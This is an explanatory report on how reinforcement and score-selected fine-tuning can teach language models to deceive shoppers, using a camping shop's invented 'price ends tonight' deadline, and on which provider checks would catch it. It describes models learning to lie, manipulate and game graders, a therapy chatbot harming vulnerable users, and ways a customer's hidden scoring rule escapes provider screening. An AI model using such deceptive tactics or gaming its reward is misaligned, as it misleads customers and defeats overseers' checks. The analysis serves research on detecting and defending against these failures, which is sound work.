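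### A reward that penalizes deception

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more honest if the reward covers honesty. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated four kinds of conversation, including a version of Lewis and colleagues' bargaining game and a conversation in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house.

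They measured deception by its effect on the listener. Suppose φ is a list of facts about the house, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the buyer's beliefs about those facts before the conversation and after the seller's $n$ messages. Before rescaling, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

The double bars denote the sum of each belief's distance from the truth. If the buyer is unsure whether there is a garage (a belief of 0.5) and the seller falsely convinces them that there is, the error on that fact grows from 0.5 to 1. An honest answer would reduce it to 0. This measure, which the researchers call belief misalignment, had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, higher than any of four alternatives.

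They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house conversations in several ways. The table gives the main results, where both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model or training | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's own chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| SFT on filtered examples | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
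| KTO, rewarding success and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarding low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced belief misalignment to 0.11, which is 77.6% below Meta's chat version and 74% below the starting model. Abdulhai and colleagues say this came without a significant sacrifice in performance, but task success fell from 0.52 to 0.40, a loss of nearly a quarter that a shop might consider significant. SFT on filtered examples produced a less honest model than PPO did but didn't reduce task success, so it may suit a customer who wants some honesty without losing task success.

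In the run that rewarded only success, deception hardly changed and the model got worse at the task. A reward that ignores honesty doesn't reliably make a model deceptive, at least when training fails to improve performance on the rewarded task.

Instructions alone to be truthful did little for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of the larger models. With those instructions, its belief misalignment was 0.75, the highest of any model the researchers compared on this task. El and Zou's sellers also had instructions to stay faithful to the product description.

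### When does dishonesty pay?

A lie can raise a reward only if the listener's belief affects the score and the truth comes out too late to lower it. Both were true in Lewis and colleagues' game, where nobody could see what an item was worth to the other side. They were also true for El and Zou's simulated shoppers, who chose between two pitches without seeing the description behind them. The shoppers never received the product, so they couldn't find out whether a watch case sold as silicone really was. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications because they have knowledge that a simulation lacks. But even with real shoppers, a reward that counted sales and not refunds would favour lying.

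How often the model misleads people before training also matters, and real rates can be far higher than the camping shop's illustrative 1%. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests cases where a company would rather not give customers what it owes them. GPT-5.1 judged that Llama-3.1-8B lied in 30% of its answers in these cases before any training. At that rate, 94% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one lie for a reward to reinforce, compared with under 8% for the shop's invented deadline.

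A model can also raise its score honestly, as with the cheap tarpaulin, so training may reinforce honest strategies instead of lies. The model can find more of these strategies when the shop sells a wide range of products and the model can search them.

A penalty for falsehood directly reduces the reward for lying, but it has to be large enough. In the shop's example, the honest pitch earns an average reward of 0.5 and the invented deadline earns 0.9. If a second grader catches half the invented deadlines and subtracts a penalty each time, the deadline earns an average of 0.9 minus half the penalty. The penalty must therefore exceed 0.8, nearly the value of a whole sale, before the honest pitch earns more. With a penalty of 0.4 and β at 0.05, the best policy still invents a deadline in 36% of its answers, down from 97% without a penalty. With a penalty of 1, the share falls to about 0.14%.

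That calculation assumes that the grader keeps catching half of the invented deadlines, but training favours whatever wording the grader misses. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, for example, stopped claiming success and began talking people out of their trips. If the catch rate fell from a half to a third, even with a penalty of 1, inventing a deadline would again increase the model's average reward.

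## Can examples picked by a score do the same?

The camping shop could train on sales without buying RFT. It could have a model write eight pitches for each of its 500 shopper questions, try them all on simulated customers, and upload the best-selling pitch for each question as a demonstration. The provider would receive a normal SFT file, but the shop would have picked every example by its score. If this works, the choice between the two services matters less than it seemed.

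### Turning a score into a training file

Researchers call the shop's procedure rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou trained their simulated sellers this way, with two pitches per product. They used the unchanged SFT loss, which contains no reward, with the winning pitch as the supplied answer. The score is used only to choose which pitches go into the training file, so training treats a winning pitch exactly as it would one from a human salesperson.

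Expert iteration repeats the procedure, with the customer sampling answers from the newly trained model each time, scoring them and training on the high-scoring ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes several well-known methods of this kind, including STaR and ReST, as SFT weighted by reward. It also notes that discarding low-scoring answers has an advantage, because training on them can make a model fail catastrophically.

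Preference training keeps the losers. The customer uploads pairs of answers to the same prompt and marks one of each pair as better. A score can do the marking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) built such a dataset by drawing two responses to a prompt and labelling the higher-scoring one "chosen". A common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same penalized objective as in RFT. For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, the loss is

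$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

It falls as the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, both relative to the reference model.

Suppose the shop pairs a pitch that sold with one that didn't for each question. In the earlier figures, 1% of pitches invent a deadline, and these sell 90% of the time, against 50% for honest ones. About nine of the 500 pairs would then have an invented deadline in the pitch that sold, and about one would have it in the pitch that didn't. The file would favour false deadlines nine to one without containing any instruction to use them.

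### Why selection and reinforcement learning pull the same way

A short proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which follows earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, connects SFT on winners to reinforcement learning. If each answer earns 1 or 0, the policy's average reward satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\, r(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\,r(y)\log \pi(y)\,] + C$$

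because any positive number $u$ is at least $1 + \log u$. The first term on the right is what SFT maximizes when its file consists of the reference model's successful answers, and $C$ doesn't depend on the policy. SFT on the winners therefore raises a floor under the average reward. The floor is exact only while the policy still equals the reference model, and it gets looser as the two diverge, which is a good reason to draw fresh samples and repeat.

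Davis and Recht (2025) go further for yes-or-no rewards and treat rejection fine-tuning and GRPO as versions of one procedure in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer to a given question succeeds. The simplest policy-gradient method raises the average of $p$, rejection fine-tuning raises roughly the average of $\log p$, and GRPO raises roughly the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. All three averages are highest when every answer succeeds, so a flexible enough model would reach that point with any of the three methods.

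Rejection fine-tuning and idealized GRPO weight questions differently during training. With eight samples per question, rejection fine-tuning gives a small gain in $p$ a weight of about 5.7 for a shopper who buys one time in ten and 2 for a shopper who buys half the time. Idealized GRPO gives them about 3.3 and 2. Rejection fine-tuning puts even more weight on reluctant shoppers because a question adds one example to the file whether one of its pitches sold or seven did.

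*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result for the case where a score ranks the answers. It trains a model to write in one attempt what it would otherwise produce as the best of $N$ attempts. SFT on the winning answers and policy-gradient updates both move the model towards that target. SFT minimizes the KL divergence from the target to the policy, and policy-gradient updates minimize the divergence in the opposite direction.

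### Best of eight, repeated

How far would the shop get? Assume that it tries each pitch on enough simulated customers to rank pitches by their true sales rates, and that training reproduces the mix of winners exactly. A pitch with an invented deadline then beats every honest pitch, so the winner has one unless all eight pitches are honest. If $p_t$ is the share of invented deadlines after $t$ rounds,

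$$p_{t+1} = 1 - (1 - p_t)^8$$

The share rises from 1% to 7.7% after one round, 47% after two, and 99.4% after three. Sessa and colleagues give the general rule that taking the best of $N$ in each of $M$ rounds is equivalent to taking the best of $N^M$ once. Taking the best of eight in each of three rounds is therefore equivalent to taking the best of 512 pitches from the original model.

A cruder score makes this much slower. Suppose the shop tries each pitch on a single simulated customer and keeps one at random from those that made a sale. Each round then multiplies the odds of an invented deadline by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, no matter how many pitches the shop samples.

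| Rounds | Invented deadlines, pitches ranked by sales rate | Invented deadlines, one customer per pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 47% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 53% |

Twenty simulated customers per pitch are enough for a good ranking. With that many, a single pitch with an invented deadline would beat seven honest ones about 99% of the time. Three rounds need 12,000 pitches, as many as the shop's RFT run, but with 20 customers per pitch, they would require 240,000 simulated decisions.

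*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a less decisive chooser. Its main example is people picking their favourite from several generated images, with the favourites used to train the next model. If the chooser sees very many samples and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(reward), then $t$ rounds of retraining give the same policy as the penalized objective with β = 1/$t$. Ten rounds would take the shop's invented deadlines to 36% and twenty to 97%, matching the earlier figures for β = 0.1 and β = 0.05.

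Ferbach and colleagues also consider mixing original data into every round, which limits how far the model drifts, though the reward still rises. If the shop filled half of each file with its staff's honest dialogues and ranked pitches perfectly, the share of answers with invented deadlines would level off at just under half.

Honest tactics can win in the same way. If the original model also suggests the cheap tarpaulin in 1% of its answers, and that suggestion sells 95% of the time, three rounds of perfect ranking leave the tarpaulin in 99.4% of answers and the invented deadline in 0.6%. RFT at β = 0.05 did worse, leaving the deadline in 27%. But the shop would need a couple of hundred simulated customers per pitch to reliably tell a 95% sales rate from a 90% one.

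Under the same assumptions, one round of best-of-two, which El and Zou ran, can at most double how often a behaviour occurs. This may partly explain why most of their increases were small. Real training won't follow this arithmetic exactly, though. Qwen's rate of invented figures in social media posts rose 2.4-fold after rejection fine-tuning, so the model did more than copy the mix of winning posts.

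### Which algorithm did the experiments test?

Two of the main experiments did not use the online policy gradients that providers sell as RFT. El and Zou used rejection fine-tuning in their experiment on sales pitches, and Williams and colleagues used KTO in theirs on simulated approval. Williams and colleagues had started with expert iteration, which used plain SFT on only the best conversations. It gave similar results but improved more slowly and less reliably, so they switched to KTO. They expect manipulation to appear whatever the training method, because they trace it to flawed feedback.

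Their experiments are therefore evidence about optimizing a model against a score. They can't show that RFT is uniquely dangerous, since the chatbots learned to deceive without it, and they don't show that an SFT job is safe. The method still affects how much harm results. When Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, they found that earlier safety training limited the harm in some of the models.

Selection also doesn't always work as well as reinforcement learning. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that SFT on filtered samples tends to fall short of standard reinforcement learning in text generation, especially for reasoning. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, choosing among candidate replies worked better than SFT on the most persuasive conversations. This may be because those conversations came from an experiment with 13 models and thousands of people, so a conversation could be selected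 because the person was easy to persuade. Candidate replies at the same point in a conversation are all for the same person. The shop's method is similar to choosing among candidate replies, since it compares pitches for the same question.

### What the provider can still read

With selected examples, the discovered strategy appears in the uploaded file. About 39 of the 500 pitches in the shop's first file would contain an invented deadline, so someone who read 20 at random would have an 80% chance of seeing at least one. It is harder to notice that anything is wrong, because "This price ends tonight" is ordinary sales copy. It is a lie only if the price will be the same tomorrow, and the provider can't tell that from the file.

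OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted a file of sales pitches that El and Zou's simulated shoppers had preferred. The resulting version of GPT-4o-mini won 58% of its sales contests against the original. OpenAI rejected their file of campaign speeches because it blocks fine-tuning on election content. The test shows that a customer can get optimized sales copy past OpenAI's screening, but El and Zou don't report how often the GPT-4o-mini pitches misrepresented a product.

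Examples that exist before training can at least be filtered. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how models learn to cheat on their rewards, removed every cheating answer from a set of selected examples before SFT. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) filtered out suspicious answers before rejection fine-tuning on maths problems with a planted loophole, which had cut the model's true accuracy from 48.4% to 5.7%. The filtering reduced cheating and improved true performance. Both studies had a clear definition of cheating. Manipulation is harder to define, and filtering did not stop Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot from becoming harmful.

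The customer also has to do more work. The shop must pay for thousands of pitches and simulated conversations, write the code that ranks them, and start a new fine-tuning job for every round. RFT does the sampling, scoring and updating in a single job, and generates all the text after the upload.

So the distinction between the two kinds of customization depends on who writes the training text, who selects it, and who can read it before training.

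| Method | Who writes the answers | What selects them | Who can read them before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on staff dialogues | The customer's staff | The customer's judgement | Customer and provider |
| Rejection fine-tuning or expert iteration | A model | The customer's score | Customer and provider, one file per round |
| Preference pairs | A model | The customer's score | Customer and provider, including the losing answers |
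| RFT | The model in training | The customer's grader | Nobody, because they don't exist yet |

In the middle two rows, the customer can read the answers but doesn't have to. A shop that automates the ranking may upload 39 invented deadlines without anyone there seeing one. A customer who wants to keep the search private can run the early rounds on an open-weight model and upload only the last file to train a closed one. The provider then has only one chance to read the examples, but the pattern would be easiest to see in that file, where 497 of the 500 replies contain an invented deadline.

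## What can a provider see before, during and after training?

If the camping shop buys RFT instead of ranking pitches itself, the provider never receives a file of winning pitches. But the provider runs the training, and usually the finished assistant too, so it could see the invented deadline at several points. OpenAI's guide to RFT describes its own checks in some detail. The service has probably closed, so the guide is now mainly useful for showing which checks a large provider thought necessary.

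### The prompts

OpenAI screened uploads for forbidden content, a step called data moderation. It checked both the training file and the test file, a smaller set of prompts for measuring progress. The screening began when the customer started a job with a file. Once a file had passed, later jobs could use it without delay.

The shop's 500 questions would pass screening, and they should, because asking whether a tent keeps out heavy rain is harmless. Microsoft requires every RFT example to end with a message from the user or the developer, so the reply that training will score can't be in the file for screening to examine. Screening could catch a customer who uploaded harmful questions, or whose standing instructions told the assistant to invent shortages, but the shop has done neither.

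A screen can also exclude a whole subject. OpenAI blocks election content, so it rejected El and Zou's campaign speeches but accepted their sales pitches and social media posts. El and Zou conclude that providers have strict safeguards for elections and "no comparable constraints" on training models to sell or to attract engagement. They tested only one provider, and they uploaded examples rather than a reward. But an RFT job for a campaign would probably have been blocked too, because its prompts would have included the candidates' biographies.

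The election rule is easy to apply because a reviewer only has to identify the subject, not judge whether the speeches are honest. A similar rule for sales would shut out every honest retailer along with the dishonest ones, so a provider can't close the gap that El and Zou found just by adding sales to the list of banned subjects.

### The grader

Suppose the shop uses a model grader and tells it to return 1 if the customer would buy and 0 otherwise. The provider can read that instruction, which is a complete and truthful account of what the shop wants. It doesn't mention deadlines because the shop hasn't thought of them. A careful reviewer would notice that the reward doesn't penalize lying, but many graders that never cause trouble don't either.

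The provider learns even less if the customer's own function computes the score. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, Bedrock sends the function each conversation with an identifier, and the function returns the identifier and a score, such as 0.85. It can also return separate measures, such as accuracy or policy compliance.

Because the function can call outside services, the shop could use a few lines of code to forward each conversation to its own server, where the simulated customer decides whether to buy. Someone who read the code would learn that the shop's server sets the score, but not how. The shop could make the simulated customer more gullible halfway through training without changing anything the provider holds. To the provider, a count of real purchases would look the same, because it would also arrive as a number. AWS recommends checking safety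 as part of the reward and making scores hard to exploit, but this is design advice to the customer.

Microsoft's endpoint grader would hide the scoring rule in much the same way. It was still in private preview in May 2026, and Microsoft had not published its interface. OpenAI's service was more restrictive in 2025. It allowed only graders that were OpenAI models or code run in a sandbox without internet access, so OpenAI held the whole scoring rule.

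According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), Tinker manages only the infrastructure and leaves the rest to the customer's script. The script can request answers from Tinker, score them on the customer's own computer and send back numbers that determine which answers to reinforce, so Tinker does not need the scoring rule.

### The rollouts

The best counterargument is that the provider has the rollouts, so it doesn't need to understand the grader. Training can't reinforce an invented deadline until the model has written one, and the model writes it on the provider's machines. The provider therefore has the question, the answer and, soon afterwards, the score, along with the answers that scored lower.

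This makes RFT easier to inspect than some kinds of SFT. With rejection fine-tuning, the provider may see only the final selection, whereas in RFT the whole search happens on the provider's hardware. If the model reasons before it answers, the provider may also be able to read that reasoning, which could show that the model had no grounds for its deadline.

The provider could even work out part of a hidden rule from the scores. At the starting rate of 1%, about 40 of the shop's first 4,000 rollouts would contain an invented deadline. About 36 of those would make a sale, compared with half of the honest ones. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the provider could find that the shop's server rewards invented deadlines, but only if it thought to compare the two groups.

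Later in training, invented deadlines would be easy to notice without statistical tests. If the share of rollouts containing one rose steadily from 1% to 97%, about 5,900 of the 12,000 rollouts would contain one. Someone who read 20 rollouts from the start of training would have only an 18% chance of seeing an invented deadline, but someone who read 20 from the end would see one in nearly every rollout. Counting uses of the word "tonight" would also reveal the change.

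The amount of text is large but manageable for a machine. OpenAI published a log entry from a real 20-step RFT job. Judging by its figures, the model wrote about 500 answers in one step, averaging 3,330 tokens of reasoning and about 46 tokens of answer. If every step was similar, the job produced about 10,000 answers and 34 million tokens. No person would read all that, but GPT-4o, the grader in this job, had already read every answer to score it.

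At each validation step, when the platform measured progress on the test file, OpenAI's service also saved the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's output for the customer to browse. OpenAI told customers to look at these records before deployment, since the model might have learned to exploit the grader. A conscientious shop could have found the deadline there in a few minutes. According to OpenAI's deprecation schedule, the tool that displayed the records was due to close on 30 November 2026.

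The checks that OpenAI documents for its own use come before and after training. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) similarly lists training-data filters, tests of the finished model and moderation of the model in use as current ways to detect an attack, but not inspection of rollouts. Providers may do more than they publish, but their documentation gives no reason to think that anyone reads the rollouts for dishonesty.

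### What the training metrics show

Providers report numbers during training, but the shop's numbers would look excellent. Microsoft tells customers that rewards should rise on both the training and validation prompts, and that a large gap between the two may mean the model is exploiting the grader. An invented deadline works equally well on both sets because the same simulated customer responds in both. With β at 0.05, the average reward on each set would climb from about 0.50 to 0.89. An honest assistant that learned to recommend a cheap tarpaulin would produce much the same curve.

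The way OpenAI chose which intermediate versions of the model to keep would have made this slightly worse. OpenAI saved a version at each validation step and kept the three with the highest average reward on the test file. In the shop's case, those would tend to be the three that invented deadlines most often.

### Recognizing a lie in a rollout

A provider that read every rollout would still have to recognize false claims. "This price ends tonight" is true in some shops. The provider doesn't have the camping shop's price calendar to check this, and it probably hasn't tested whether the tent keeps out rain.

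An automated check works better when it has the facts. El and Zou gave GPT-4o the product description along with each pitch. In their validation test, a human check of 20 sales pitches agreed with GPT-4o on 18. That is encouraging, but only ten of the 20 pitches were honest, and a sample that small could easily miss a false-alarm rate of several per cent. GPT-4o flagged only about 1% to 3% of the sales pitches in the main experiment, so a large part of those flagged could be false alarms.

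A provider that doesn't know the facts can still check whether a claim has any support in the prompt. If the shop's prompts never mention prices, the assistant had no basis for its deadline. This check would catch many invented claims, including the deadline, but it could also flag claims that happen to be true. The shop could also, perhaps innocently, add a vague line about changing prices to its standing instructions, which would make the deadline look better supported.

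Some manipulation contains no false claim to check. One booking assistant talked people out of their trips by mentioning the weather, and a filter missed this even though it was given the record of the failed booking.

Harm that affects few users is also hard to find by sampling. If a chatbot targeted only 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and every conversation with them were harmful, a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have a one in three chance of seeing a harmful one, and would need to read 149 for a 95% chance. A single harmful conversation might still look like an ordinary mistake unless the reviewer noticed what kind of user it involved.

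### The finished model

OpenAI's test of the finished model had a separate pass threshold for each of its 13 categories. OpenAI's table covers:

- violence, hate, hate with threats, and harassment with threats
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- instructions for self-harm, and statements of intent to self-harm
- sensitive data, and highly sensitive data
- advice on how to commit illicit acts, such as shoplifting
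- propaganda, meaning praise or help for an ideology that OpenAI's policies rule out
- advice that violates OpenAI's policies in other ways.

No category's name refers to deception or manipulation. The last category is broad enough to include some deceptive advice, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it does. A false deadline in a sales pitch doesn't obviously belong in any of the categories.

How OpenAI ran the tests may matter as much as the categories. A customer's log in the developer forum post *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that, for an SFT job on GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI validated the files, trained the model for 47 minutes and then evaluated it against its usage policies with a test called "refusals_v3". In another forum thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, customers report error messages from the same test for categories such as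 hate and illicit acts.

The test's name suggests that it sends the model harmful requests and checks whether the model refuses. That would be a good way to find the weakened refusals that SFT can cause, but it would reveal little about the camping shop's assistant, which might refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still lie to shoppers. To catch the false deadline, a tester would have to play a shopper who hesitates over a tent and know that the offer wasn't ending.

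Customers also learned which categories their model had failed, so that they could correct the training data. This helps when the failure was accidental, but a dishonest customer can use the same information to work out what to hide.

### How other providers compare

Microsoft's checks cover fewer categories. Its page on safety evaluation for fine-tuning mentions manipulation among the challenges of customized models, but the evaluation covers violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Microsoft uses the same categories before and after training, and customers can't change the thresholds. A more recent page on Microsoft's risk and safety evaluators lists the same four categories and describes the result as an overall percentage of undesired answers, which can stay low when a model harms only a few users.

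That evaluation page lists GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, none of which Microsoft offers for RFT, but RFT models probably undergo a similar test. Microsoft automatically pauses an RFT job when its cost reaches $5,000 and lets the customer deploy the latest version. According to a separate Microsoft announcement, a paused job produces a deployable version only after a safety evaluation.

Microsoft runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, doesn't store training data for this purpose, and records only whether the model is deployable. This protects confidential data, and a hospital or bank might not buy the service without that protection. But if shoppers complained about a shop's assistant a year later, Microsoft could tell from these records only that the assistant had passed the evaluations.

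| Service | Where the customer's reward can come from | Checks in the provider's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RFT | An OpenAI model or sandboxed code | Screening of training and test files, then 13 categories for the finished model |
| Microsoft Foundry | A model, sandboxed code or, in preview, an outside endpoint | Four categories for the data and the finished model, documented for GPT-4 models |
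| AWS Bedrock | A model or a function that can call outside services | None described in the RFT overview |
| Tinker | The customer's own script | Terms of use and an acceptable-use policy |

The last two rows need some caution. In its overview, AWS advises customers to watch for falling validation scores, rising variance and rewards that stall below 0.15, which all concern whether training works. The overview doesn't describe a content screen or a test of the finished model, but Bedrock may still have them. Thinking Machines Lab may also have checks that its published terms don't describe.

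### The model in use

A provider that hosts the finished assistant can see what it tells real shoppers. Microsoft analyses both prompts and replies for harmful content and signs of abuse. But a filter that examines one reply at a time would not flag "this price ends tonight".

After deployment, a provider can detect some false claims by comparing conversations from different days. If the assistant tells shoppers on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday that the same tent's price ends tonight, at least some of those claims are false, and the provider can see this without the shop's price list. The lie is harder to recognize during training because those conversations have no real dates. However, the provider would have to keep and compare conversations, and the comparison only works for claims that the passage of time can disprove, so it would not show whether the tent leaked.

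Shoppers can come back the next day and check the price, so they may complain to the shop or a consumer regulator before the provider notices anything. This is harder if the assistant has kept something from them.

The provider loses this opportunity if the customer runs the model elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker lets customers download the weights they have trained, so the company may never see a customer's assistant talk to a shopper.

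### What the rules forbid

Providers have had rules against deceptive uses for years. In 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that companies publish terms prohibiting material harm through "spam, fraud, or astroturfing" (astroturfing is faking public support), according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its services to manipulate or deceive people. In 2025, AWS's Responsible AI Policy also prohibited "intentional disinformation or deception".

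A rule against "intentional" conduct covers the fraudster, and probably the shop that finds out about the invented deadlines and keeps them. It probably doesn't cover a shop that has never read its assistant's conversations, because the strategy came from training and the shop may not know about it. A provider would need a broader rule to act against that shop, and a way to find out what the assistant was doing.

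Tinker customers agree to Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) when they use the service. Those who use weights the company itself makes available must also follow its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which takes precedence if the two conflict. The policy also covers modified versions of the model, so it still applies after fine-tuning.

Consumer law depends less on what the shop intended. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which El and Zou used to define misrepresentation, prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, and one matches the shop's problem almost exactly: falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. The shop would struggle to defend the deadline by explaining that its assistant learned to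 say it from a simulated customer.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

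The rule is relevant to RFT because it covers effects as well as objectives. A reward for sales can produce a manipulative assistant even if the shop's only objective was revenue. According to the Act's introductory text, a company need not have intended the harm. But because the rule uses the word "purposefully", people could still dispute whether it covers a technique that nobody chose.

The requirement of significant harm excludes more cases. Overpaying for a tent probably isn't serious enough, but a therapy chatbot persuading a dependent user to try methamphetamine very likely is. The older ban on false deadlines is therefore more useful in the camping shop's case, since it applies to the sentence the shopper reads, regardless of how the assistant learned to write it.

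## Which safeguards work when the uploaded data look harmless?

A ban on false deadlines takes effect only after the shop's assistant has used one on a shopper. To prevent this, a provider has to act before the assistant goes live, preferably before or during training. Two recent defences address a more deliberate misuse, in which a customer trains a model with a reward that favours harmful answers. Studies have found that such a reward can undo the model's refusals even though the customer supplies no harmful answers. Both defences prevented most of that damage in tests on fairly small models, but neither was designed for a reward based on sales.

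### Testing a grader with known harmful answers

The first defence finds out what a customer's grader rewards by sending it answers that the provider already knows to be harmful. The provider doesn't have to see the scoring rule, so this could also work when the grader runs on the customer's own computers. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, describe the procedure:

1. The provider prepares a second model that answers harmful requests.
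2. For each prompt, the model in training writes a group of answers, and the provider swaps some of them for answers from the second model. In the main experiments, it swapped 6 out of 24.
3. The customer's grader scores the whole group. The provider doesn't reveal which answers are the bait.
4. The provider takes the average reward of the bait and subtracts the average reward of the model's own answers.
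5. If the result is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group. Training then discourages the answers that the grader scored highest.
6. The update uses only the model's own answers, so the model never learns from the bait directly.

For example, if the bait averages 8 and the model's own answers average 1, the difference is 7. An answer that earned 5 now counts as −5.

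Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups that a harmful reward had scored. Early in training, it also wrongly flagged up to 75% of harmless groups. The harmless task was a card game that requires arithmetic, and at first the model almost never solved it, so all its answers scored 0. The bait usually scored 0 too, and the method treats a tie as a warning. These false alarms did less damage than their number suggests, because reversing scores that are all 0 changes nothing. Once one of the model's own answers succeeds and the bait still fails, the bait scores lower and the warning disappears.

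Each test mixed training on a harmful reward with training on a harmless task. Another model then rated how harmful the trained model's replies were.

| Harmless task | Harmfulness without and with Bait | Task success without and with Bait |
|---|---|---|
| Card arithmetic | 28.6 → 6.8 | 91.9% → 95.7% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 59.4 → 14.5 | 50.1% → 49.1% |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 61.1 → 22.0 | 62.0% → 61.1% |

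The card-game model did best. Across three sets of harmful questions, its harmfulness score averaged 4.84 before training, 25.1 after unprotected training and 5.6 after training with Bait. Results on the other two tasks are less reassuring because they varied widely from run to run with Bait. Bait made training 3.8% longer and used 46.7% more memory, since the provider has to keep the second model loaded. When Huang and colleagues tested a customer who knew how the defence worked, Bait missed up to about 30% of the harmful groups, but the finished model was hardly any more harmful.

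### Making refusals hard to train away

Token Buncher, Feng and colleagues' proposed defence, changes the model before any customer can train it. It exploits reinforcement learning's need for varied rollouts. If every rollout for a harmful prompt is the same refusal, they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model has nothing to learn from.

The researchers measure variety by entropy. For the next token, with probability $p(v)$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, it is

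$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.69. If it gives one of them 99.9%, the entropy is about 0.008. Feng and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the size of an update can't exceed a constant times the square root of the average entropy. Reducing the average entropy to a hundredth of its value therefore reduces this limit to a tenth, regardless of the reward.

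The defence itself uses reinforcement learning to lower the entropy. It rewards the model for low entropy on 10,000 harmful prompts and penalizes it for moving away from its original behaviour on 800 ordinary prompts. A second component, the Token Noiser, randomly spreads the small probability left over for tokens other than the refusal. If a customer later trains the model to refuse less, it should produce nonsense instead of a usable harmful answer.

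After harmful training, unprotected models gave harmful replies about 63% of the time on average, compared with about 0.6% for protected models. These averages cover three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, four reinforcement-learning methods and two sets of harmful questions.

Protection had little effect on performance in ordinary use. Scores on two maths tests and a general knowledge test rose or fell by less than 3 percentage points, and creative writing scores barely changed. However, the protected models refused slightly more harmless requests, with compliance 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points lower.

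Token Buncher depends on the harmful prompts the provider thought to include. When the harmful training used prompts very unlike these, about 14% of replies were harmful. Adding some of those prompts to the defence and training it for another 100 steps cut this to 0.5% or less. A protected reasoning model still gave harmful replies about 12% of the time. Token Buncher targets reinforcement fine-tuning, so a provider that also sells supervised fine-tuning needs a separate defence for that.

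### Would either defence notice the camping shop?

A bait test would not flag the tent shop. Suppose the provider slipped instructions for making a weapon in among the replies about tents. Those instructions would sell no tents and earn a reward of 0, while the model's own pitches would average about 0.5. The bait's reward minus that average would be negative, which is the correct result because the shop's reward doesn't favour that sort of harm.

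Token Buncher wouldn't help either. It removes variety only from replies to harmful prompts and is designed to preserve variety elsewhere, because customers need it. In Feng and colleagues' tests, RFT on school maths improved a protected model about as quickly as an unprotected one. A question about rain is an ordinary prompt, so 1% of the replies would still invent a deadline, and training could reinforce those replies. A provider could extend the method to sales questions, but an assistant that always gives the same pitch can't learn a better one, even if the better pitch is honest.

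### A probe made of false sales pitches

The idea behind Bait applies to the shop better than the harmful answers Bait uses. The provider could write pitches with invented deadlines, send them to the shop's grader and see how often the simulated customer buys. Based on the shop's figures, these pitches would average 0.9, compared with 0.5 for honest ones.

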